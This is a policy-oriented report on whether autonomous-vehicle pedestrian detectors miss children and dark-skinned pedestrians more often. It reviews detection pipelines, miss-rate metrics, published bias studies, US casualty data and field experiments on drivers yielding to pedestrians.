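# Protecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians in the regulation of autonomous vehicles

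## How a car detects a pedestrian, and how its misses are counted

Autonomous vehicles are cars, vans and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. To avoid hitting pedestrians, they rely on a pedestrian detector, software that locates people in data from cameras or other sensors. Every detector misses some people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors from published research, and all eight missed children more often than adults. Differences by skin tone were mostly small and did not always disadvantage the same group. Because most pedestrians are adults, a detector can have a low overall miss rate and still have a high one for children.

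A regulator concerned about unequal detection has to decide whether manufacturers should publish or file performance figures for each group, and whether a vehicle should have to meet a minimum standard for each. Children and dark-skinned pedestrians are useful to compare because they raise different problems. A child's smaller body gives sensors less to detect, and a test track can reproduce it with a child-sized mannequin. Skin tone is harder to label in an image and to reproduce on a track, and in law it is closely related to race.

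### From the sensor to the brakes

A car can detect pedestrians with cameras, radar, lidar or thermal cameras. A camera records in fine detail the light that a pedestrian's skin and clothes reflect, but it needs light to work. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. It works in the dark and measures distance and speed directly, but its picture is coarse, and a child's small body returns a weaker echo than a car does. Lidar uses laser pulses to build a cloud of points. It emits its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but it collects fewer points from a small or distant body, and some dark materials return less of the pulse. A thermal camera detects heat, so it also works in the dark, but on a hot day skin and road can be nearly the same temperature. Many ordinary cars have only cameras and radar, while many driverless taxis also have lidar.

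The detector then searches the sensor data. In a camera image, it draws bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the supposed people, and gives each box a confidence score. Body size matters a great deal at this step. A person's height in the image, in pixels, is roughly *f* × *H* / *Z*, where *H* is the person's real height, *Z* is the distance from the camera and *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* at 1,000, an adult of 1.75 metres is 50 pixels tall at a distance of 35 metres. A child of 1.10 metres, about the height of a five-year-old, reaches 50 pixels only when the car is 22 metres away.

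Li and colleagues followed the usual research practice of labelling only people who were at least fifty pixels tall in the image, with little or no occlusion (part of the body being hidden behind something else). Their test would probably have left out the child between the parked cars.

Detectors also miss more pedestrians in darkness and when contrast, the difference in brightness between a person and the background, is low. Li and colleagues found that the eight detectors missed an average of 19 percent of adults by day and 38 percent by night. Skin tone could affect the contrast in a camera image, although clothing covers most of a pedestrian's body.

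Next, tracking software links the boxes from successive images into one moving person and estimates speed and direction, which gives the car several chances to detect each person. Misses tend to come in runs, however, because a child who is small, dim and half behind a car in one image looks much the same a tenth of a second later. A detector with a 40 percent miss rate would miss the same child five times running only about 1 percent of the time if the images were independent, but because they aren't, the true figure is higher. A miss rate from still images therefore can't be converted into a probability of collision without knowing how long the runs last. Occlusion also makes tracking harder, because the software can't start tracking a child behind a parked car until the last moment, when the child emerges.

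Prediction software uses the track to estimate where the person will be over the next few seconds. Behaviour matters more than size at this stage. Children dart out, stop and turn back, and a model based mostly on adults' movements may predict theirs badly.

The last step is braking, and late detection can leave the car too little distance to stop. As a crude simplification, suppose a detector finds everyone who appears at 50 pixels or larger and nobody smaller. A car travelling at 60 km/h that takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 28 metres to stop. With the camera above, it would stop before reaching the adult but hit the child at about 33 km/h.

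### Counting misses

The standard measure is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians actually present that a detector fails to find:

miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of pedestrians the detector found, and FN (false negatives) is the number it missed. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 87, the miss rate is 13 percent.

To decide whether a detector has found a pedestrian, researchers compare its box with the true box, drawn by a human annotator. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. Li and colleagues used the usual cut-off, counting an overlap above 50 percent as a hit and anything less as a miss.

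Under this rule, the same error in position is more likely to count as a miss when the figure is small. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, an overlap of 60 percent, so the person counts as found. If the person is instead 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the error is still 10 pixels, the boxes share 500 pixels out of 1,500, or 33 percent, and the person counts as missed. Position errors tend to shrink with the figure, so the effect is smaller in practice. Still, some of the measured gap between children and adults could come from the scoring, since a car might well brake for a person whose box is 10 pixels off.

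The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold, the score above which a detector's guess counts as a pedestrian. The maker sets it inside the vehicle's software. (It has nothing to do with a performance threshold, which is a regulator's pass mark for the vehicle.) Here are some invented figures for one detector and 100 pedestrians, 90 of them adults and 10 of them children:

| Confidence threshold | Adults missed, of 90 | Children missed, of 10 | Overall miss rate | False detections | Precision |
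|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 | 5 | 23% | 2 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 13% | 10 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 5% | 60 | 61% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts misses from 23 to 5 but raises false detections (boxes with no pedestrian in them) from 2 to 60. In the middle row, the miss rate is 10 percent for adults and 40 percent for children. The overall rate is 13 percent, which is so close to the adult rate that a reader who saw only the overall figure couldn't tell that children were missed far more often.

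Precision, in the last column, is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a pedestrian. Researchers often plot precision against the share of pedestrians found, at every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the average precision, and a perfect detector scores 1. Average precision is useful for ranking detectors in a laboratory. It is less useful for judging a car, which runs at thresholds its maker has chosen, because it also covers many thresholds that no maker would use in a car it sells.

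Average precision is also hard to calculate for each group, because it depends on false detections. A lamp post that the software mistakes for a person is neither a child nor an adult, so there is no obvious group to assign it to. Li and colleagues also had trouble identifying false detections, because they had left small and half-hidden people unlabelled and a correct box around one of them would have looked like an error. They compared groups on the miss rate alone.

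That choice is reasonable for research but risky as a model for regulation. A maker could push the miss rate close to zero for every group by lowering the confidence threshold, but the car would then brake for shadows. Any miss rate therefore needs to be reported with the number of false activations, in which the vehicle brakes for a hazard that is not there. A single false detection seldom causes a false activation, because tracking discards most boxes that appear in only one image. A false activation is dangerous because the vehicle behind may run into the car.

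### Two kinds of system and two routes to market

Automatic emergency braking, which makers fit mostly to cars with human drivers, applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked. The driver remains the pedestrian's main protection, so a maker can tune the system to brake late and only on strong evidence. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, at least in some conditions, such as on the mapped streets of one city. A driverless taxi has no driver to notice a pedestrian the system misses. But the system controls the speed all the time, so it can slow down early for an object it is unsure about, which causes little disruption if the object turns out to be a dustbin. A detector's miss rate can therefore be tolerable in one kind of system and dangerous in the other.

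The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle meets federal standards and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. European countries use type approval, under which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. An approval authority can therefore ask for figures by group before it approves a model. NHTSA would have to require them in advance, through a standard or a reporting duty.

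In May 2024 NHTSA issued a standard that requires nearly all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking, for pedestrians as well as vehicles, by September 2029. The agency expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reported that by April 2026, further regulatory action, lawsuits and a freeze by the Trump administration had left car makers unsure whether, when and in what form the standard would take effect.

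### Casualties by age, light and race

Nearly all the vehicles in the official casualty figures had human drivers, so the figures describe the roads that automated vehicles are joining but don't measure how those vehicles perform.

NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes in 2024, including 172 who were 14 or younger. That is 0.29 deaths per 100,000 children, compared with 2.08 per 100,000 for the whole population. Children made up 18 percent of the population, according to NHTSA's *Children* (2026), and 2 percent of the pedestrians who died. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projects 6,732 deaths for 2025, a fall of 7 percent.

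Children make up a larger share of pedestrian injuries than of deaths. NHTSA estimates that 71,635 pedestrians were injured in 2024 and that 6,615 of them, or 9 percent, were children. Children who are hit survive more often than adults, perhaps because they tend to be hit on slower streets, so deaths alone understate how often cars strike them. The death and injury counts both leave out anyone in a pushchair or wheelchair or on a skateboard, as well as crashes in parts of car parks and in private driveways, such as when a car reverses into a toddler at home.

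The number of deaths in a group is the product of how many encounters its members have with vehicles, the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, and the chance that the collision kills. A detector mainly affects the chance of a collision. The 2 percent therefore doesn't prove that children are at little risk when they meet a car. Their risk of death per encounter would be about a seventh of the average if they accounted for 18 percent of all encounters, but more than twice the average if they accounted for 1 percent. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, the United States has no good national data even on the miles people walk.

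Of the pedestrian deaths in 2024 with known lighting, 76.5 percent happened after dark. Jackson and colleagues put the share at 48.6 percent for those aged 15 or under and about 87 percent for those aged 16 to 44, and note that children are less likely to be walking on roads at night. A detector that did badly with children in the dark might therefore cause few deaths because few children were out, even though each child who was out faced a high risk.

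Official data by race are older and less complete. Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, and NHTSA takes it from death certificates. The latest federal figures, in NHTSA's *Race and Ethnicity* (2025), cover 2021. About one in six of the pedestrians who died that year were recorded as multiracial, other or unknown, and so fall outside the named groups. The first column below divides those deaths by population. The second comes from *Dangerous by Design 2026* (Cova, Mathew and Simon, 2026), a report by the advocacy group Smart Growth America.

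| Group | Pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people, 2021 | Per year, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Black | 3.8 | 3.67 |
| Hispanic | 2.3 | 1.99 |
| White | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Asian (second column includes Pacific Islander) | 0.8 | 0.87 |

The order of the groups changes again when they are ranked by injuries. Hunter's *Non-white pedestrians more often end up in the ER for vehicle-related injuries* reports federal health data for 2021 to 2023 in which Asian pedestrians went to emergency rooms at 2.23 times the white rate, Black pedestrians at 1.93 times and Hispanic pedestrians at 1.7 times.

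Researchers have made a serious attempt to adjust for exposure by race, but not by age. Raifman and Choma (2022), in *Disparities in Activity and Traffic Fatalities by Race/Ethnicity*, divided the average yearly deaths from 2016 to 2018 by the miles that people reported in a 2017 national travel survey. They found 40.92 deaths per 100 million miles walked among Black Americans and 18.77 among white Americans, a ratio of 2.2. In darkness the ratio rose to 3.4. Miles walked don't measure encounters with cars, and a mile beside a fast six-lane road is more dangerous than a mile of quiet pavement. Raifman and Choma list poor walking infrastructure and slower emergency care among the possible explanations for the disparity, but they did not test for causes.

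Even so, the night-time figure matters for automated vehicles, because a detector could miss light-skinned and dark-skinned people equally often and still miss far more of both after dark. Those extra misses would probably do the most harm to the people who already die most at night. Sanders and Schneider's *An exploration of pedestrian fatalities by race in the United States* found that, among pedestrians killed from 2012 to 2017, Black and Native American victims were significantly more likely than white victims to have died in darkness. Black and Hispanic victims were also more likely to have been under 16.

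## Tests of research detectors for skin tone and age

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) compared how accurately detectors locate light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians. They used photographs from BDD100K, a large public collection taken from cars driving in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area by day and night. The collection marked people with boxes but did not record their skin tone, so they had to add those labels.

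The test used the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how readily it burns in the sun. Types 1 to 3 were grouped as light-skinned and types 4 to 6 as dark-skinned. Using only two groups could hide a problem that affected only people with the darkest skin.

Wilson and colleagues found labelling harder than they expected. In a trial on a random sample of pedestrians, even a single annotator often labelled the same person differently on different occasions, largely because many of the pictures were tiny. The researchers therefore kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. The part of the collection meant for training detectors had 4,979 such people. Three crowd workers looked at each one and chose between light, dark, impossible to tell and not a person. A skin-tone label counted if at least two of the three agreed on it, which left 2,724 light-skinned and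 789 dark-skinned people, about 71 percent of the 4,979. Wilson and colleagues themselves labelled the people in the validation set, the photographs that researchers hold back for testing. It had 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people.

The 10,000-pixel minimum restricted the test to people close to the car. A standing adult whose box is 63 pixels wide and 160 tall only just qualifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, that adult is about 11 metres away, and a car at 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop. The car therefore has to detect pedestrians well before they are close enough for an annotator to judge their skin tone. The test can't show whether skin tone affects detection at that greater distance.

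### A gap in how tightly the boxes fit

Wilson and colleagues ran eight versions of two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, on the validation photographs. All eight had a higher average precision for light-skinned people. The researchers reported a gap of 4 to 10 percentage points, and its size depended heavily on how closely a detector's box had to match the true one. The table gives the average for the eight detectors, first for everyone and then without partly hidden people.

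| Overlap needed to count as a hit | Light-skinned, everyone | Dark-skinned, everyone | Light-skinned, fully visible | Dark-skinned, fully visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Average of ten levels from 50% to 95% | 59.2% | 54.6% | 63.5% | 58.7% |

The gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people almost disappears when a detector's box has to overlap the true box by the usual 50 percent, but it is 11 points when the required overlap is 75 percent. The detectors evidently found dark-skinned people about as often as light-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them.

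How much that matters to a pedestrian depends on the size of the error. If the detector's box for the adult whose box is 63 pixels wide is the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 73 percent, which passes the 50 percent test and fails the 75 percent test. At 11 metres, those 10 pixels correspond to about 11 centimetres on the road. An inaccurate box is a much smaller problem than failing to detect the person at all, but it can still do harm, because a car that relies on cameras may estimate how far away a person is using the point where the bottom of the box meets the ground.

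Some of the gap may also come from the way annotators drew the true boxes. A person's box in BDD100K often includes an umbrella or a suitcase, which it usually doesn't in COCO, the general photograph collection on which developers had trained the eight detectors. A detector trained on COCO would therefore tend to fail the 75 percent test on anyone with luggage, and if a larger share of the 100 dark-skinned people happened to be carrying something, that alone would widen the gap. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the designs on BDD100K itself, its gap at 75 percent overlap was 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 points for the same design trained on COCO.

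### Occlusion, darkness and training

Wilson and colleagues then looked for causes of the gap. They tested whether dark-skinned people were harder to detect because they were more often partly hidden by other people in crowds. Leaving out everyone who was partly hidden raised both groups' scores but left the gap about as wide as before.

Time of day didn't explain the gap either. In daylight photographs, the detector trained on BDD100K scored 63.9 percent for light-skinned people and 58.4 percent for dark-skinned people at 75 percent overlap, about the same gap as in all the photographs together. At night it scored higher for dark-skinned people, at 53.2 percent compared with 41.7 percent for light-skinned people. But the night photographs included only 15 dark-skinned people, so this result is weak evidence about detection in the dark.

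The third possible cause was that the training photographs had about 3.5 times as many light-skinned people as dark-skinned people. A detector learns by adjusting itself to reduce its total error over all the training examples, so errors on light-skinned people could count for up to 3.5 times as much in the total. Wilson and colleagues retrained the detector several times, multiplying the weight of errors on dark-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 and 10. With a weight of 3, the score for dark-skinned people at 75 percent overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 percent. The score for light-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4 percent, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Reweighting is still an attractive remedy because it helped both groups in this test.

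### How many people the test needed

The weakest part of the study is its size, and Wilson and colleagues were open about it. They estimated the margin of error for a score based on *n* people as:

margin = √(ln(1/δ) / *n*)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the true score lies outside the margin, which they set at 5 percent. The margin is 17 points either way for the 100 dark-skinned people and between 8 and 9 points for the 387 light-skinned people. Both margins are larger than most of the gaps they found. They calculated that a test would need about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people to confirm a true gap of 5 points. The margins would then be 1.6 and 2.7 points, which add up to less than 5. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many people who appear large enough in the images to label.

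Wilson and colleagues drew some confidence from finding the gap with different detectors and training settings. However, most of these repeats used the same 100 dark-skinned people, so every detector would have shown the gap if those people happened to be hard to box accurately. The gap also appeared in the larger set of training photographs, which is better evidence.

### A second skin-tone gap, later withdrawn without explanation

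In the first version of their paper, released in August 2023, Li and colleagues reported that the miss rate, averaged over eight detectors, was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. Two of the detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, accounted for much of the difference, each missing 38.78 percent of dark-skinned people.

In the version of October 2024, the same two detectors miss 3.80 and 4.44 percent of dark-skinned people. The average gap is now 0.44 points, and it runs the other way, with light-skinned people missed slightly more often. These are the miss rates in Li and colleagues' revised version:

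| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 5.21% | 3.80% |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 8.33% | 4.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.91% | 3.30% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.21% | 3.04% |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 42.55% | 43.98% |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 61.38% | 64.77% |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 52.94% | 54.88% |
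| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 59.65% | 59.44% |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 30.15% | 29.71% |

The first four are general object detectors, which also find things such as cars and traffic lights. The last four are pedestrian-specific, and their skin-tone figures are the same in both versions, so the whole change came from the general detectors. If the 7.52 points were a simple average of the eight detectors, as the later figures are, the gap for the four general detectors must originally have averaged about 13 points. It now averages 2.5 points in the opposite direction.

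The revised version doesn't mention the earlier result or give any reason for the change. Both versions used 3,513 skin-tone labels, of which 789 in the revised version are for dark-skinned people. Since 38.78 percent of 789 is 306, YOLOX and RetinaNet apparently each missed exactly 306 dark-skinned people in the first version, although their designs are different. In the revised version they miss 30 and 35. An error in handling the photographs or counting the results would explain the identical numbers more easily than a shared weakness would, though this is a guess.

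Three of the four general object detectors now show a statistically significant difference by skin tone, and all three miss light-skinned people more often, by between 2.17 and 3.90 percentage points. None of the pedestrian-specific detectors shows a significant difference, but their results deserve less weight because no car maker would choose a detector that misses half the people standing close to the car. Everyone with a skin-tone label was large in the picture, yet these four detectors missed between 43 and 65 percent of them, while the general object detectors missed less than 9 percent. The pedestrian-specific detectors may have missed so many because the surroundings were unfamiliar. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the same four designs in versions that developers had trained on CityPersons, a collection of photographs from German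 cities.

The revised result and the 2019 study conflict less than their summaries suggest, because Li and colleagues used the 50 percent overlap, at which Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap. However, the two studies are not independent tests. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' crowd-labelled photographs, so both studies cover the same American places, the same two broad groups and only people near the car. A mistake in how the crowd workers judged skin tone could affect both.

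The revised figures also do not rule out a modest gap in either direction. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, the margins of error for 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned people add up to 9.5 points. The night figures are even less conclusive, because the percentages imply that only 119 dark-skinned people appeared in the night photographs. On average, the detectors missed 47.17 percent of light-skinned people and 44.01 percent of dark-skinned people at night, a difference of 3.16 points that was not statistically significant. A similar difference between women and men at night, 3.37 points, was significant because the night photographs included more than 2,500 men and women.

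The earlier figures still circulate. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* reported the 2023 preprint under a headline that puts skin colour first. In June 2024 *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* repeated the finding that older detectors were more likely to miss dark-skinned pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the 2019 study as finding that precision was 2.8 points lower for darker-skinned people in low light. But 2.8 points was one detector's average gap across all the photographs, and at night that detector did better on dark-skinned people. A rule based on the 7.52-point gap would rely on a number that Li and colleagues have since replaced.

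### The gap between children and adults

The difference between children and adults changed much less when Li and colleagues revised their paper. It was about 20 percentage points in the first version and is 20.14 points in the revised one, where detectors missed 43.89 percent of children and 23.75 percent of adults on average.

Li and colleagues used four sets of street photographs. Three came from European cities (CityPersons and the EuroCity daytime and night sets), and the fourth was BDD100K. Two annotators independently judged from appearance whether each person was a child or an adult. They agreed closely, and a third person helped settle disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults but only 591 children: 233 in CityPersons, 190 in BDD100K, 100 in the EuroCity daytime set and 68 in the night set.

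Despite the small number of children, all eight detectors missed a larger share of children than of adults in each of the four sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and set. Unlike the skin-tone gaps, the age gaps also exceed the combined margins of error. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, the margins for 591 children and 19,524 adults add up to 8.4 percentage points, and the smallest gap for any detector, CSP's, is 12.7 points.

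Li and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of children in their test photographs had distorted the comparison. They kept all the children and randomly removed 80 percent of the adults. The gap hardly changed, so the large number of adults in the test did not create it. A shortage of children in the training photographs may have done so, but the experiment could not test this because the detectors were already trained.

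The detectors missed 63.20 percent of children and 37.72 percent of adults at night, compared with 41.25 and 18.80 percent by day. Darkness therefore raised the miss rate by 22 points for children and 19 for adults. The percentages imply that the night photographs contained 71 children, 68 of them in the European set, so the figure for a single detector could easily be wrong by 11 points in either direction. This sample is large enough to support the finding that detectors miss more children than adults at night, but too small to support Li and colleagues' further conclusion that the gap grows after dark.

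A small sample can also hide a gap, as Li and colleagues' results for rain show. In dry weather, all eight detectors had a significant gap between children and adults. In rain, three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors no longer did, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias. But the average gap was almost the same, at 21.28 points in dry weather and 21.57 in rain. The rain sample had fewer children, and the percentages imply that there were only 20. With so few, even a 20-point gap can fail to reach significance, and a manufacturer could present such a result as proof that its system treated everyone alike.

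The choice between a ratio and a difference can be just as misleading. Faster R-CNN missed 26 percent of the children and CSP missed 50 percent, so a child would be much better off in front of a car with Faster R-CNN. By ratio, however, CSP looks far fairer, because it missed children only 1.3 times as often as adults, while Faster R-CNN missed them five times as often. Faster R-CNN's ratio is high mainly because it misses so few adults.

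*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found the same problem in older detectors. The detector with the lowest overall miss rate missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it still detected more children than the next-best detector. Brandão concluded that it could still be the right choice for a car maker, and that the decision would be harder if one detector were better overall but worse for children.

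### How much of the gap comes from body size

Li and colleagues found that children tended to have smaller boxes than adults in their photographs, and that people the detectors missed tended to have smaller boxes than those they detected. Size may therefore explain the gap, but other differences between children and adults may also contribute.

A direct test would compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image. An adult of 1.75 metres would have to stand about 1.6 times as far away as a child of 1.10 metres. If detectors missed both equally often, size would explain the gap. If they still missed more children, something else would have to contribute, such as children's proportions, movements or rarity in training photographs.

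Brandão's study found a gap in miss rates between children and adults even among people who were fairly close to the camera. It used urban photographs in which most people were close enough for their age to be visible. To reduce the effect of box size, it left out people who were far away or mostly hidden. Of the 33 detectors tested, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 with the lowest miss rates. On average, the 33 detectors missed children 1.3 times as often as adults, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The best 24 missed them 1.4 times as often, a difference of about 7 percentage points.

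The ratio is smaller than the 1.8 in Li and colleagues' averages, as expected if size caused part of the gap. But the comparison is loose because the two studies used different detectors and photographs. Brandão reduced the effect of size without removing it, since children close to the camera still have smaller boxes than adults who are equally close. The study was also small, covering 589 people, of whom 7 percent, or about 41, were children. Brandão did all the labelling, and the photographs were not taken from cars.

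Khoshkdahan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a much larger sample. They tested whether posture affected detection of 194,909 pedestrians in photographs from 31 European cities, using five pedestrian-specific detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector from 2025. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people whose legs were apart or bent. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind.

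They then repeated the tests using only people at least 110 pixels tall, about half of the total, and the differences by posture barely changed. Some large, nearby people can therefore be harder to detect than others for reasons unrelated to size. The study had no labels for age, so it can't show that this applies to children. Its results also only partly support the common suggestion that children's lively movements make them harder to detect. The detectors were better at finding people with bent or separated legs, which a running child has, but worst at finding people seen from the side, as a child crossing in front of the car would be.

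The study's findings on occlusion are probably more important for children. Hiding a lower-body joint, such as a knee or an ankle, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A parked car with a bonnet 0.9 metres high would hide about half of a 1.75-metre adult but more than four-fifths of a 1.10-metre child, including the legs and much of the torso. Li and colleagues' 20-point gap does not cover such cases, in which a child's height is likely to matter most.

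The annotators may also have confused size with age. They had no birth dates and judged age by people's bodies, so they may have labelled a tall twelve-year-old as an adult and a small one as a child. That would concentrate the smallest people among those labelled children and make the gap look more like an effect of size than of age. This may not matter much for a car, since a short adult has the same disadvantage in the image as a child of the same height.

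Size appears to affect some detector designs more than others. YOLOX and RetinaNet, one-stage detectors that search the whole image in a single pass, missed 42 and 44 percent of children. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two-stage detectors that first pick out promising regions and then examine each one, missed 26 and 27 percent. Two-stage detectors are usually more accurate but slower. A driving system has to process images quickly, so a maker who chooses a faster detector may get one that misses more children.

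### Training photographs and light

Children are rare in the photographs used to train and test detectors. They made up 3 percent of the people Li and colleagues labelled and 7 percent of those in Brandão's study. Brandão points out that children are often in school when photographers or survey cars are on the streets. Detectors trained mostly on adults may come to rely on adult body proportions.

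Brandão found some signs that the choice of training photographs mattered. Six detectors trained on a combination of the INRIA and Caltech collections had miss rates 10 points higher for children than for adults, while two trained on an extended version of INRIA had miss rates 8 points lower for children. But two detectors are too few to establish much, and they may also have differed from the others in design.

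Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, though on posture and occlusion. They tested one version of YOLOv12 before and after further training on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a person's left ankle raised the miss rate by 32.7 percentage points before the extra training and by 20.9 points after it. The overall miss rate at that threshold rose slightly, from 19.8 to 22.9 percent. Extra training can therefore narrow a gap between groups even when the detector misses more people in total, and this would count as an improvement under a rule based only on the gap.

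Confidence thresholds also affect the gaps between groups. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised CSP's threshold from 0 to 0.75, its overall miss rate rose from 12.6 to 52.2 percent, and the difference in miss rate between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 5.8 to 13.6 percentage points. A maker that raised the threshold to reduce false detections could therefore widen the gap between groups without changing the detector.

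If the main problem is children's size in the image, more photographs of children will have a limited benefit, and a sharper camera could help more. Doubling the focal length in pixels to 2,000 would double the distance at which a child of 1.10 metres is 50 pixels tall, from 22 to 44 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h could then stop in time in the earlier example. However, the car would have more data to process or the camera would have a narrower field of view. If the main problem is training, the maker can keep the same camera and collect more pictures of children, although Brandão warns that privacy laws and restrictions on photographing children may make this difficult.

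Li and colleagues sorted their photographs into three levels of contrast. At the lowest level, detectors missed 44.75 percent of light-skinned people and 44.02 percent of dark-skinned people. At the highest, they missed 26.78 and 27.36 percent. Low contrast made both groups much harder to detect, but the two groups' miss rates were similar at both levels. However, the test measured contrast across the whole photograph, so it would not identify cases where only the person was hard to see. A dark-skinned person in dark clothing against an unlit hedge, for example, could have very little contrast in an image that also contains bright headlights. Contrast made little difference for children, whom detectors missed 44.35 percent of the time at the lowest level and 41.61 percent at the highest.

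### Newer detectors, other sensors and real cars

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that YOLO11, a more recent general object detector, did better on darker skin than on lighter skin, but the differences between groups were generally small. The test used a collection of photographs called FACET, which labels skin tone on the ten-tone Monk scale instead of the six Fitzpatrick types. Because the photographs and labels were new, the test checks the earlier results without relying on the BDD100K crowd workers. But FACET is not a collection of driving scenes, so the result may not apply to small figures on a dark road.

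Newer designs might be less sensitive to skin tone because many of them use attention, a technique that lets the software compare parts of an image that are far apart. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* suggests that such a detector may respond to the shape of the whole person instead of the few pixels of exposed skin. This would help less with a distant child, whose whole figure covers so few pixels.

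Other sensors would change the comparison, but the camera tests don't show how. Lidar and thermal cameras do not depend on the visible colour of a person's skin, but the software that interprets their data also learns from examples, and Brandão warns that lidar data can be unbalanced too. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) describes work by Kim and colleagues in which detectors that combined thermal and ordinary images performed poorly in unfamiliar conditions because their training data was unbalanced. The paper itself is about whether a car gives way to a pedestrian it has already detected, which can differ between groups even when detection does not.

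All the detectors in these studies were research software that anyone could download. Li and colleagues note that Apollo, the driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses YOLOX, so research and commercial detectors are sometimes similar. But a manufacturer would normally retrain such a detector on its own photographs, choose its own confidence threshold and combine the results with tracking and other sensors. A production car would therefore probably miss far fewer than 44 percent of children, though it could still miss a larger share of children than of adults.

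## Yielding to pedestrians by human drivers and language models

After a car detects a pedestrian, it must decide whether to yield, meaning to slow or stop so that the person can cross. The chance that it yields to a pedestrian is the chance that it detects the person multiplied by the chance that it yields to a person it has detected. Suppose a car detects 98 percent of both light-skinned and dark-skinned people waiting at a crossing, then yields to 90 percent of the light-skinned people it detects and 80 percent of the dark-skinned people. Overall, it yields to about 88 percent of light-skinned people and 78 percent of dark-skinned people, even though it detects both groups at the same rate.

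Such a gap is more likely in some designs than in others. If the software that plans the car's movements receives only a position, a speed and the label "pedestrian", it has no information about skin tone, but it could still yield less to people whom the car tracks badly. Software that works directly from the image, or from a written description of the scene, receives information about skin tone, and it may have picked up human habits if it was trained on human driving or writing.

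### Field experiments on human drivers

Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2014), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, tested drivers at a marked crossing on a one-way street in central Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three white men in their twenties, of similar height and build and in identical clothes, took turns walking up to the kerb, facing the traffic and waiting. Observers counted the cars that passed before one yielded and timed the wait. Each man made 15 crossings, and the analysis used 88 of the 90.

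The Black men waited 9.79 seconds on average, 32 percent longer than the white men, who waited 7.40. An average of 2.02 cars passed a Black man before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white man. Both differences were statistically significant. The first car stopped in 49 percent of trials with Black men and 56 percent with white men, but that difference was not significant. Most of the gap came from the cars behind. Judging from the percentages, when the first car drove on, the next one stopped in about 10 of 20 trials with white men and in only two or three of about 22 with Black men. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the car in front.

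The men stayed on the kerb, and Oregon law requires drivers to stop only once a pedestrian has stepped into the crossing, so the experiment measured courtesy rather than obedience to the law. It also relied on only six men, and the statistical tests treated their 88 crossings as independent. If one man looked less determined to cross, that would affect all 15 of his crossings. Even if race had no effect, the three Black men would have the three longest average waits one time in 20.

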